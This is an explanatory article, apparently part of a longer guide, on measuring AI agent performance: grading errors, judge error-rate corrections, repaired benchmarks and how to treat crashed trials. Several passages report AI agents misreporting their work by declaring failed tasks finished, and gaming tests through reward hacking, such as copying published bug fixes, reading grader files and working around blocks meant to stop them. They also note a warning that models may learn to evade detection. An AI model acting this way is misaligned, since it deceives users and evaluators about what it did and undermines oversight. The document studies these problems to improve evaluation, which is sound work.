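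Web agents also declare tasks finished when they have failed. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder, and four of the six text-based agents declared almost every run finished, although 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. In one task, the site gave a forged message that a product return had gone through, and Gemini-3.1-Pro declared the task finished without checking the order's status. These rates come from tasks built to mislead, so they are probably higher than in ordinary use.

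Some false claims are hard to spot because most of the work is sound. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to a new branch in the main repository, and the change request the user wanted to update tracked a branch elsewhere.

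The outcome of a run should decide whether it counts as a success, but the agent's own claim of success or failure is still worth recording. *CodeActionBench* (2026) compares each claim with an independent check. It counts an *overclaim* when the agent reports success on a failed attempt and an *underclaim* when it reports failure on a successful one. If two agents both succeed 60% of the time, one that reports its failures is more useful than one that always reports success.

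### Unexpected solutions and side effects

A designer usually has one solution in mind, and a capable agent may find another. Anthropic's engineers describe a τ²-bench task in which Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in an airline's policy to get the customer a better result than the designers had planned, but the grader marked the run as a failure. Anthropic considers this a fault in the test, which is right if success means getting the customer what they wanted. An airline that wrote the policy to prevent such changes might still want the run to count as a failure, so the instruction has to state whose interests the agent serves.

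Anthropic generally advises grading what the agent produced, not the steps it took. A grader that requires certain tool calls in a certain order will fail any agent that finds a shorter route. The exception is a step that matters in itself, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing the account.

An agent can also do what it was asked but cause damage elsewhere. It may fix one function and break another, or book the right flight and cancel somebody else's. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking both the parts of the environment that the task should change and the parts it should leave alone. SWE-bench Verified does this for code by rerunning tests that passed before the agent's change. Existing tests don't cover everything, so METR's maintainers still found patches that broke other code.

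A check for side effects can be unfair if the agent doesn't know about it. In query-optimize, a task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents had to speed up a database query. The grader required the database file to be byte-for-byte identical before and after the trial, but the instruction didn't rule out changing the file. The maintainers kept the check and added the restriction to the instruction.

### Partial completion

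A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. Anthropic recommends giving the first agent partial credit. If grader $i$ gives result $r_i$, from 0 to 1, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, the partial score is $\sum_i w_i r_i$. Under a strict criterion, the trial succeeds only if every $r_i = 1$.

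Partial scores can distinguish between agents that never finish a task, as the milestones in the Fudan study did. But an average of partial scores is easy to misread. An agent that always completes three of the four equally weighted steps in a refund task, but never issues the refund, scores 75%. An agent that completes all four steps in three quarters of its trials and none in the rest gets the same score.

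A criterion that requires every check to pass is hard to meet when a task has many checks. The legal benchmark HarveyAI-Lab has about 60 per task. If an agent passes each one 99% of the time, independently, it passes all 60 only 55% of the time. Grading errors add up in the same way. If each check wrongly fails good work 1% of the time, also independently, 45% of perfect answers will fail overall.

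METR's reviewers also rated how close each patch was to being acceptable. The human-written patches averaged about 90%, although the reviewers accepted only 68% of them, so much of their disagreement was about the last small improvements. When METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success, the gap between the tests and the reviewers stayed about the same. Reporting a partial score next to the strict pass rate allows this kind of comparison, as long as the evaluator fixes the weights and thresholds before seeing the results.

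### How grading errors change the pass rate

Let $p$ be the true success rate, $\alpha$ the false-pass rate (the share of failed trials that the grader passes) and $\beta$ the false-fail rate (the share of successful trials that it fails). A share $p$ of trials succeed, and the grader passes $1-\beta$ of them. A share $1-p$ fail, and the grader passes $\alpha$ of those. The observed pass rate is therefore

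$$q = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha.$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of 2,000 trials, and the grader misjudges 5% of successes and 5% of failures. The grader passes 95 of the 100 real successes and 95 of the 1,900 failures, so the measured success rate is 9.5%, nearly double the true rate. Half of the recorded successes are false.

For an agent that truly succeeds 95% of the time, the same grader produces a measured success rate of 90.5%, and half of the recorded failures are actually successes. False passes therefore matter most when success is rare, as in a test for a dangerous ability that few agents have, while false fails matter most when agents have nearly mastered a benchmark.

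Rewriting the formula as $q = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)p$ shows that if two agents face the same error rates, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by $1-\alpha-\beta$. Their order stays the same as long as this factor is positive. But error rates can differ between agents. Anthropic's guide reports that some tasks in METR's time-horizon collection told agents to reach a certain score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction failed, while models that ignored it and kept optimising did better. The false-fail rate was higher for models that followed instructions more closely, which could have reversed a ranking.

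### Correcting for known error rates

An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}.$$

In the example above, $(0.095 - 0.05)/0.90$ recovers the true rate of 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges. METR's adjustment for its reviewers is the special case with $\alpha = 0$. If maintainers accept 68% of good patches and 34% of a model's patches, the corrected rate is $0.34/0.68 = 50\%$.

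The judge's error rates are rarely known in advance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a sample of trials that people have also graded, and derives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. When success is rare, this can be the largest source of uncertainty in the corrected success rate. For example, if the judge passes 9.5% of all trials and wrongly fails 5% of successful ones ($\beta$), the corrected rate is 7.1% if it wrongly passes 3% of failed trials ($\alpha$), and 2.8% if it wrongly passes 7%. Estimating $\alpha$ to within two percentage points either way takes about 460 failed trials graded by people.

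The correction also becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator approaches zero, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. If both error rates are 30%, the formula divides by 0.4, so a chance error of 4 points in the observed rate becomes 10 points in the corrected one. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that when a judge reports a rate of 0%, nobody can put a limit on the true rate without human grades. Such a judge may miss every real case, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, and the formula then gives 0 divided by 0.

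Error rates from one set of agents and tasks may not apply to another. Datacurve found that the tests in SWE-Bench Pro rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. At those rates, a perfect agent would score 76%, yet the best models have scored 80.3% on the benchmark's public tasks. Correcting their score for both error rates gives an impossible 106%. Datacurve's figures may be off, because it used 30 randomly drawn tasks and had a language model judge which solutions were correct. The stronger models may also meet the tests' hidden requirements more often than the ten configurations Datacurve studied.

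Grading errors also tend to be concentrated in particular tasks. One faulty test may reject every correct solution to its task, while the next task is graded without error. An average correction doesn't identify the faulty tasks, so it is better to find and repair them.

### What repairs did to scores

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%, mostly because of a change of scaffold, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team that runs the leaderboard. Replacing the team's own scaffold with Claude Code raised the score to 78%. Corrections to the grading added the other 17 points. The team changed 8 tasks from fail to pass after checking the answers by hand, and removed one task whose data was no longer online.

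The main grading fault was in the range of accepted answers. The designers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range those runs predicted. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that failed for answering 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, so few got far enough to expose such faults.

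The 95% for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code is not directly comparable with the other scores on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, because it was checked by hand and the others were graded automatically. The automatic grader may also have rejected correct answers from some of the other agents.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated review and attempts to cheat it before its release. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) announced version 2.1, which corrected 28 of its 89 tasks. Buchanan and colleagues sort the faults into three categories, and some tasks belong to more than one:

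| Fault | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The instruction and the tests disagreed | 16 |
| Software or web content that the task relied on had changed | 12 |
| Memory, time or other resources were too tight | 8 |

The May announcement counted nine tasks in the second category, so the boundaries are partly a matter of judgement. The effects on individual tasks were large. These are average pass rates over all the agents tested:

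| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| query-optimize | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

On the first three tasks, the tests had often rejected agents' valid solutions. The decline on overfull-hbox occurred because the grader had been passing wrong outputs. A faulty setup had left it without the correct answer to compare against.

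Across 19 agents, repairing tasks changed scores by up to 12 points and ranks by up to three places, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958. Strong agents gained the most, while the two weakest lost accuracy, probably because most of the repaired tasks were hard ones that they seldom solved. The old scores therefore distinguished fairly well between agents of very different ability, but were a poor measure of how many tasks each agent could do.

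When an instruction and a test disagree, a maintainer can change either. An earlier repair by the company Z.ai usually added the test's unstated requirement to the instruction. Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often loosened the test to accept any correct solution, because telling the agent what the grader expects gives away part of the answer. Loosening the test is better when the requirement is arbitrary, such as a particular file name, but a requirement that matters to the user belongs in the instruction. By version 4.0 in August, Terminal-Bench had fixed another 19 tasks and removed 8.

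SWE-Bench Pro was in worse condition. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 of the tasks broken. A separate review, in which five software engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken. Some tests required details the instructions never mentioned, and others were so incomplete that partial fixes passed. Some instructions left out requirements or were misleading.

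A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes a task whose tests require a wrong answer. The agent has to implement an operator meaning "is not one of". The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test expects false. The benchmark's designers copied the tests from the original project, which had this bug at the time.

The true share of broken tasks could be above 30%, since the reviewers checked only the tasks that the filter had flagged. If 30% are broken and the best models pass 80.3% of all tasks, they must still pass at least a third of the broken ones, either because the tests are too easy or because the models guess what the tests check for. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a score. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, and has now withdrawn that recommendation.

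In OpenAI's earlier audit, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks. OpenAI had chosen tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, so the figure doesn't describe the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tasks are sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are faulty. Faults matter most in tasks like these, because as agents improve, a growing share of the tasks they still fail are ones that nobody could pass fairly.

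### Reference solutions and transcripts

A *reference solution* is a known correct solution that the evaluator runs through the grader. If it passes, the task is possible and the grader accepts at least one correct answer. Anthropic's engineers advise writing one for every task, and suspect that a task is broken when a leading model fails it in every one of many trials. Rerunning the reference solution later reveals tasks that have stopped working because outside software changed. Buchanan and colleagues rely on this check because the cheaper AI auditors they tried often disagreed about which tasks had stopped working for this reason.

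Checking that a grader passes the reference solution doesn't show whether it would also pass a wrong one, since a grader that accepts everything would pass both. Zhang and colleagues therefore run several other attempts through each grader. An attempt that does nothing must fail, and so must a near-miss. A correct solution that differs harmlessly from the reference, for example by looking up a record it didn't need, must pass. On some benchmarks, they also delete the grader's checks one at a time to confirm that each deletion causes at least one of their attempts to be graded wrongly.

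People still have to review unexpected test results. When Zhang and colleagues cut short or damaged the reference solutions to 33 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, the official tests accepted 44 of the 133 altered versions. Manual review found that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, for example because the cut had removed only a line that printed a message. The other 10, on 6 tasks, were false passes. The unaltered reference solutions failed or gave no verdict on 32 of the 66 tasks the researchers started with, which they attribute to their own computing environment. A failed reference solution is therefore worth investigating, because the machine may be at fault.

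Reading transcripts reveals faults that nobody thought to test for. A failed trial's transcript shows whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected good work, and several failures at the same unexplained point suggest an error in the task. Evaluators should read successful trials too, because checking only the failures, as the CORE-Bench team did when it corrected Opus 4.5's score, finds false fails but not false passes.

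Reading a small random sample of passed trials gives only a loose upper limit on the rate of false passes. If an evaluator reads 30 and finds no false passes, up to about 10% of all passes could still be false, at 95% confidence. Reading 300 without finding one would lower that limit to about 1%.

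## Runs that pass without doing the task

The transcript of a successful run sometimes shows that the agent took a *shortcut*, meaning it passed without using the ability the task is meant to test. An agent asked to fix a bug might copy the finished fix from the web or tamper with the program that checks its work. Many researchers call this *reward hacking*, a term that comes from training, where models can learn to earn rewards in ways their developers didn't intend.

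Shortcuts and grading mistakes are different ways for a run to pass without doing the task. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that read a book chapter, stopped without writing the required summary, and got full marks for an empty file. The agent had no strategy, and the fault lay entirely in the grader. When an agent takes a shortcut, the grader may work as its designers intended. For example, a copied bug fix does fix the bug, but it is weak evidence that the agent could have fixed it alone.

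An unexpected solution can look like a shortcut but still require the ability under test. The agent that found a loophole in an airline's policy, for example, had to read and understand the policy. Memorised answers are a separate problem. They come from the model's training data, so the transcript shows no lookup and closing off the environment doesn't remove them.

Definitions differ on borderline cases. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. Shao and colleagues ask whether the score still depends on the ability being tested, so a score can be misleading even if the agent follows every rule. If a task permits web searches, an agent that copies a public fix may not be cheating under METR's definition, but Shao and colleagues would consider its score misleading.

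Agents sometimes take shortcuts even when they understand the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that when researchers asked OpenAI's model o3 whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times.

### Why unattended runs hide shortcuts

Someone watching a run would probably notice the agent opening a file of answers. An unattended harness just records a pass, which evaluators are less likely to investigate than a failure.

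An impossibly high score can reveal that an agent took a shortcut, and in 2025 METR found many cases by inspecting runs with such scores. But many tasks are graded only pass or fail, so a run that uses a shortcut gets the same score as one that does the task. For those tasks, METR had a language model read the transcripts. When METR compared the two methods on one set of runs, they found five cases in total, but only two were found by both. Both methods also raised so many false alarms that people had to review the flagged runs.

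Shortcuts can also be concentrated in a few tasks. METR detected them in 0.7% of o3's runs on one collection of tasks, but in every run of one task from another collection. An evaluator who reads 30 random transcripts has only a 19% chance of seeing a shortcut if 0.7% of runs contain one.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating by coding agents, found that a model judge detected unambiguous cheating very well, and that adding tests the agent couldn't see helped very little. Detection is harder when the submitted code looks like ordinary, competent work. Shao and colleagues describe a deliberately constructed case in which a program scored 0.639 instead of 0.018 because it relied on a predictable pattern in the test data. A reviewer would have to know how the benchmark generated that data to see anything wrong.

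Telling the agent not to cheat may not help either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's figures for one task, with 20 runs for each wording. The model o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs both with the original instruction and with an added request not to cheat. Newer models may respond better, but an evaluator can't assume that forbidding a shortcut will stop an agent from taking it.

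### The AutoLab audit

AutoLab is a benchmark of 36 long research and engineering tasks, such as writing a fast sorting program or training a very small neural network. In July 2026, Shao and colleagues published an audit of all 36. For each task, they examined the instruction, the environment's design, what the agent could see, what it submitted and how the grader scored it. They also used the record of the agent's actions when available.

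One method checks whether the test made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. A program first selects suspicious events from the transcript. A language model then judges each event and cites evidence, and further checks confirm that the cited evidence exists. The method counts a score as misleading only if the shortcut or a fault in the grader raised it.

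The audit found an exposed task, meaning one with a flaw of this kind, in 24 of the 36 cases:

| Main source of the exposure | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The grading or timing procedure (evaluation pipeline) | 11 |
| Information the agent was not supposed to have (hidden state) | 8 |
| A publicly known answer | 4 |
| A predictable pattern in how the task was generated | 1 |
| None found | 12 |

The evaluation pipeline and hidden state together account for 19 of the 24. In one typical fault, the agent could read files that the grader needed. In another, a timed test used the same input in every round, so a program could reuse an earlier answer instead of computing it again. Designers can fix both by keeping the grader's files outside the agent's environment and generating new, secret inputs for each measurement.

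The paper's abstract reports "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks. This figure is the share of tasks that were exposed, not the rate of cheating. In one exposed task, the agent was supposed to search for an efficient sorting method but reproduced a published one and received full marks. In another, the agent could have read the expected results in files, but it wrote a genuine program and never used them. One of the 24 faults could lower a score by forcing a zero whatever the agent did.

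A shortcut makes a benchmark less reliable even when the agent being tested doesn't use it. That agent's score is unaffected, but the next agent may use the shortcut, and the two scores will then measure different things.

The same study found much clearer evidence of use on Frontier Science, a benchmark of scientific research questions. The judge considered the score misleading in 67% of 494 passing runs by two models, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied from it. Runs that closely matched the source scored 0.850 on average, compared with 0.403 for the rest. The judge probably missed some cases, because in 53 runs that people also labelled, it caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied. It also wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine solutions.

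### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from bugs that software projects have already fixed, so the fix is often on the public web or in the project's version history. Resetting the environment removes files left by earlier trials, but it doesn't remove the fix from these places.

In June 2026, the AI coding software company Cursor published an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. Another model read each transcript without being told whether the run had passed, and judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the published fix instead of working one out (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). Jain gives no error rate for the auditing model.

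Cursor then removed the projects' history and blocked internet access, except to approved sources of software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Given the 63% figure, the score would have fallen to about 32% if every run that retrieved a fix had failed without it. Assuming that results on the other tasks stayed the same, Opus 4.8 solved about 74% of the tasks whose fixes it had previously looked up, so it had often copied answers that it could have worked out.

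Cursor has an interest in the result because it sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own. But Composer 2.5 did worse than Opus 4.8, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions, which suggests that losing ordinary internet access, such as for reading documentation, doesn't explain the larger drops.

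Unstated requirements in some SWE-bench Pro tests may also explain some of the fall. A copied fix meets them automatically, but an agent working alone can miss them, so 73.0% may understate what Opus 4.8 can do. The size of the fall also depends on Cursor's setup. Cursor used copies of the environments from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later history, and attempts to cheat became more common when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

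Independent evidence supports the claim that the problem exists better than it supports Cursor's figures. Shao and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI developer Tencent, examined 130 SWE-bench Pro runs they had already flagged as suspicious and confirmed a shortcut in only 14 (11%). Suspicious runs should contain more shortcuts than average, so probably either retrieval was much rarer in their setup or their standard of proof was stricter. Rogero describes an Anthropic analysis of another benchmark, in which Opus 4.6 recovered the answer key in two runs and tried and failed in sixteen. Nobody outside Cursor appears to have published a repeat of the restricted test.

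Jain concludes that newer models cheat far more than older ones, although GPT models didn't show the same increase. The studies in Rogero's review have mixed results on whether newer models cheat more. A model's behaviour on one benchmark also doesn't reliably predict its behaviour on another. Opus 4.6 hardly benefited from open access in Cursor's tests, but METR found that it tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of a different benchmark.

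### How to score a run that used a shortcut

Suppose an agent passes a share $h$ of its runs by doing the task and a share $c$ by a shortcut, and fails the rest. Let $r$ be the share of the shortcut runs that it would have passed by doing the task if the shortcut had not existed. The table shows four scores an evaluator could report, with an example based on Cursor's figures for Opus 4.8, which give an $h$ of about 32% and a $c$ of about 55%. The 32% and 71% in the table are calculated from those figures, and Cursor measured the other two scores.

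| Treatment of shortcut runs | Score | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | $h + c$ | 87% | Passing by any means |
| Count as failures | $h$ | 32% | Passing honestly while a shortcut is available |
| Exclude | $h/(1-c)$ | 71% | Passing in the runs that remain |
| Repair the task and rerun | $h + cr$ | 73% | Passing when the shortcut is closed |

Like a timeout, a shortcut leaves the agent's honest result unknown. Counting the shortcut runs as failures gives a lower bound on the agent's honest score, and counting them as successes gives an upper bound. Excluding them gives the right score only if the agent would have done as well on those runs as on the others. That was roughly true of Opus 4.8, but an agent that cheats mainly when it is stuck will have its hardest tasks excluded, and its score will be too high.

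In a 2025 post, METR described excluding successful cheating from its reported results, which could mean either dropping those runs or giving them no credit. METR's page on time horizons describes a clearer procedure for 2026. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, then several people review them and decide any score changes. The standard rule is to count cheating attempts as failures.

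METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored attempts that involved cheating, which it detected more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimated time horizon at a 50% success rate was 11.3 hours when these attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours when they counted as successes, and 71 hours when they were discarded. The 71-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

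METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Publishing all three figures was still right, because a reader who saw only 11.3 hours would not know how much the result depended on how METR treated cheating.

When only a few runs use shortcuts, evaluators can simply count those runs as failures and report how many there were. When the upper and lower bounds are far apart, they need to repair the task and run it again. This costs more, and agents may look for another shortcut. Rogero reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked some routes to the code-hosting site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block. Evaluators therefore have to check the transcripts of the new runs too.

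### When resourcefulness counts as ability

One can reasonably argue for leaving the shortcuts in. An engineer who finds a published fix for a bug should normally use it, and an agent that searches well is more useful than one that doesn't. Jain accepts that broad access can be a legitimate part of a test. On this view, 87.1% is the fairer score for Opus 4.8, because the restricted test takes away a tool the agent will have at work.

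However, a newly discovered bug in a company's private code has no published fix, so open-access scores can mislead a buyer. In Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting by 2.8 points with open access but trailed it by 4.5 points under the restrictions. A company that chose between them on the open-access scores might have picked the weaker agent for its own code.

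A better basis for allowing or forbidding a resource is whether it will be available where people use the agent. Public documentation usually will be, so a test should normally allow it. The answer to a new problem and the grader's hidden files won't be. An agent that breaks into its grader has shown some skill at hacking, which a safety tester should record as a separate result, not as a pass on the original task.

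Shortcuts may become less common. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But METR warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to avoid detection. Closing a shortcut protects the score even if models have learned to cheat in ways a monitor would miss.

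## Crashed and invalid runs: what to count, drop or run again

Faults in the testing machinery mostly produce failures that an agent may not deserve. For example, a trial usually fails if the connection to the model drops or the computer shuts down the agent's container. A trial that such a fault ends or spoils is called an *infrastructure failure*. The evaluator can count it as a failure, drop it or run it again.

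Suppose that out of 100 trials, 50 pass, 44 fail and 6 crash. The pass rate is 50% if the evaluator counts crashes as failures and 53.2% (50 out of 94) if the evaluator drops them. It would have been 56% if all six crashed trials had passed. This six-point range is wider than the gap between many neighbouring entries on a leaderboard.

### Whose fault is a crash?

Out-of-memory crashes are the hardest to classify. In bn-fit-modify, a task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network (a statistical model of how variables depend on one another). Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* explains that some models start by installing the standard data-science packages. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch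 and stay within the limit. An evaluator might blame the limit, since many engineers would install the same packages, or the agent, since a method that needs less memory was available.

A workable rule is to classify a crash by whether the harness supplied the resources that the task specifies. If the container crashed while using less memory than the stated limit, the crash is a harness error. If the agent exceeded the limit, the trial is an ordinary failure, much like a timeout. This rule needs a precise limit, and Anthropic found that a single number for each task isn't precise enough.

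### When dropping or rerunning biases the score

Dropping crashed trials is reasonable if they would have passed as often as the others, as when a network fault is equally likely to interrupt any trial. But a stuck agent tends to run longer, which gives a fault more time to occur, so the crashed trials would perhaps have failed more often than the others. Dropping them would then make the score too high.

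Dropping trials can also change the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent has 100 trials at each of two tasks. It passes the easy task 90 times. The hard task crashes at random in half of its trials, and the agent passes 5 of the other 50. Its pass rates on valid trials are 90% and 10%, which average to 50%, but pooling those trials gives 95 passes out of 150, or 63%. Calculating each task's pass rate first and then averaging the rates removes this error, as long as every task has some valid trials.

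Rerunning crashed trials keeps the mix of tasks the same, but it gives the agent another chance. Suppose an agent chooses a method that uses too much memory half the time, and always crashes when it does. With its other method, it succeeds 80% of the time. If the harness reruns every crash until the agent finishes, the score is 80%, but someone using the agent on the same machine would see it succeed in only 40% of attempts. UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, part of the documentation for the institute's testing software Inspect, warns that if a bug affects only some kinds of task, those tasks get more attempts and may have a higher chance of success. Inspect records the original errors, and the documentation advises checking whether the retried trials have noticeably different results from the rest.

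Evaluators also bias the success rate upward if they look for faults only among failed trials. If an agent normally succeeds half the time, but a poor connection affects 20 of 100 trials, it might pass 40 of the 80 unaffected trials and only 5 of the 20 affected ones. Dropping all 20 affected trials gives the correct rate of 50%, while dropping only the 15 that failed gives 45 out of 85, or 53%.

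### Anthropic's experiment with resource limits

Anthropic ran the experiment it published in February 2026 after finding that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. Container errors were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. The software that runs containers has separate settings for the guaranteed allocation, which it reserves in advance, and the hard limit, above which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so even a brief spike in memory use could end a trial. The company that hosted the leaderboard's containers let them exceed their allocation temporarily, so the two were running different tests even though both had followed the same specification.

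Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1×) to no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

| | Strict limit (1×) | Three times the limit (3×) | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure errors | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Score compared with 1× | – | about 2 points higher | 6 points higher |

Between 1× and 3×, errors fell by 3.7 points, but the rise in the score was within the range of chance (p = 0.40, meaning luck alone would produce a difference at least this large 40% of the time). Most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway, because the agent was exploring when it ran out of memory and was not on its way to a correct solution.

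Above 3×, errors dropped by another 1.6 points, while the score gained almost 4. Even if every trial saved from crashing had passed, that would explain only 1.6 points of the gain. The rest must come from trials that would otherwise have run to the end and failed. With more memory, agents could install large packages, start expensive subprocesses and run demanding test suites. Extra resources therefore mainly prevent crashes up to about three times the recommended amount, and beyond that they also make the tasks easier.

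Anthropic tested only six settings, so the turning point is approximate. The 2-point rise below that point could still be a real effect, despite its p-value of 0.40. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with other Claude models, the effect went in the same direction but varied in size. Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested models from other companies.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at several memory settings. Scores rose with each increase, but were only 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory.

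Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed resource allocation and a higher hard limit for each task. Evaluators should choose the two so that scores at the lower and upper settings differ by no more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the recommended amount meets this condition and removes about two thirds of the infrastructure errors. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% over 445 trials with this arrangement, according to the reference page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*.

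A small experiment meets the condition too easily. With few trials, chance could account for even a large difference, so a generous limit would look harmless. The calibration therefore needs at least as many trials as the comparisons it is meant to protect.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until evaluators report these settings. The top five entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard range from 78.2% to 83.4%, a smaller spread than the 6 points that resources alone produced on version 2.0. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard*, the instructions for the software that runs the benchmark, prohibits custom time limits and resources. This makes the entries more comparable, but it fixes only the stated amounts, and the discrepancy Anthropic reported arose because two systems enforced the same amounts with different strictness.

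### Written rules for invalid trials

Evaluators who write down an exclusion rule mostly agree that an agent's own mistakes should count, but they disagree about what to do with other failures. In *HATS*, Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps and websites, and reran only trials that failed because of the environment, such as when the simulated phone stopped responding or a network error occurred. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) drop such trials instead.

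Sediqin and colleagues run each task five times to measure how stable the results are. A classifier separates infrastructure failures from genuine ones, using the record of how the run ended, the transcript, and counts of what the agent used. Signs of an infrastructure failure include exhausted credit with the model's provider, a dead container, and a run with no tool calls. They exclude these failures and calculate stability from the remaining runs.

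A killed container and a lack of tool calls are possible signs of an invalid run that are easy to check automatically, but the agent can also cause them itself. It can kill its own container by using too much memory, and it makes no tool calls if it refuses the task in its first message. If either sign is enough to exclude a run, the evaluation drops some of the agent's own failures.

Dropping runs without replacing them also leaves less data on some tasks. When Sediqin and colleagues applied their rule to public runs of Terminal-Bench 4.0, they excluded runs that had failed because they lacked a GPU, which left a few tasks with fewer than five runs. In their main study, 87 of 108 tasks completed all five repeats with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they drew the 50 tasks for comparing agents from those 87. The comparison therefore covers only tasks that had run reliably with one of the agents.

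The research organisation Epoch AI handles errors from the companies that host models differently depending on what it is testing. It found that these companies' faults are the largest source of errors in its evaluations, especially for new models. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off responses, and others rejected requests because they had received too many. Before publishing a model's scores, Epoch AI resolves all such errors, except in unusual cases. When it compared the hosts themselves, it allowed three retries and then counted the trial as a failure. Both rules make sense, since a host's reliability should affect the result only when the host is being tested.

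Inspect lets the evaluator choose how to handle errors. By default, it stops the whole evaluation at the first error. The evaluator can instead set a number or share of errors to tolerate, and Inspect then leaves those trials unscored. With a tolerance of 10%, the evaluation in the earlier example would run to the end despite its six crashes, although they could change the result by six points. Another setting grades whatever the agent had produced before the error.

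Graders can fail too. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four trials: one correct, one incorrect, one that ends in an error, and one in which the judge model returns an unreadable verdict. Inspect reports 50% because it counts only the first two. If the error had occurred while the agent was working, and the evaluator had chosen to grade the unfinished work and found it incorrect, the score would be one out of three.

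Under the policy, an agent fails the trial if it ignores the required answer format, but the trial has no score if the judge's output is unreadable for the same reason. The distinction is sensible, but the summary can hide the missing verdict. When a task has one correct trial and one without a verdict, Inspect's default averaging gives the task full marks and reports no unscored results for it. An evaluator has to look at the individual trials to find the missing verdict.

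Automatic reruns also need a stopping rule, because some trials hang every time and restarting them indefinitely would keep the evaluation from finishing. Inspect lets the evaluator record these trials as errors and move on. A second setting blocks this option when too many trials are unfinished, since that suggests a general outage rather than a few bad trials.

### Refusals and tool faults in 6,390 transcripts

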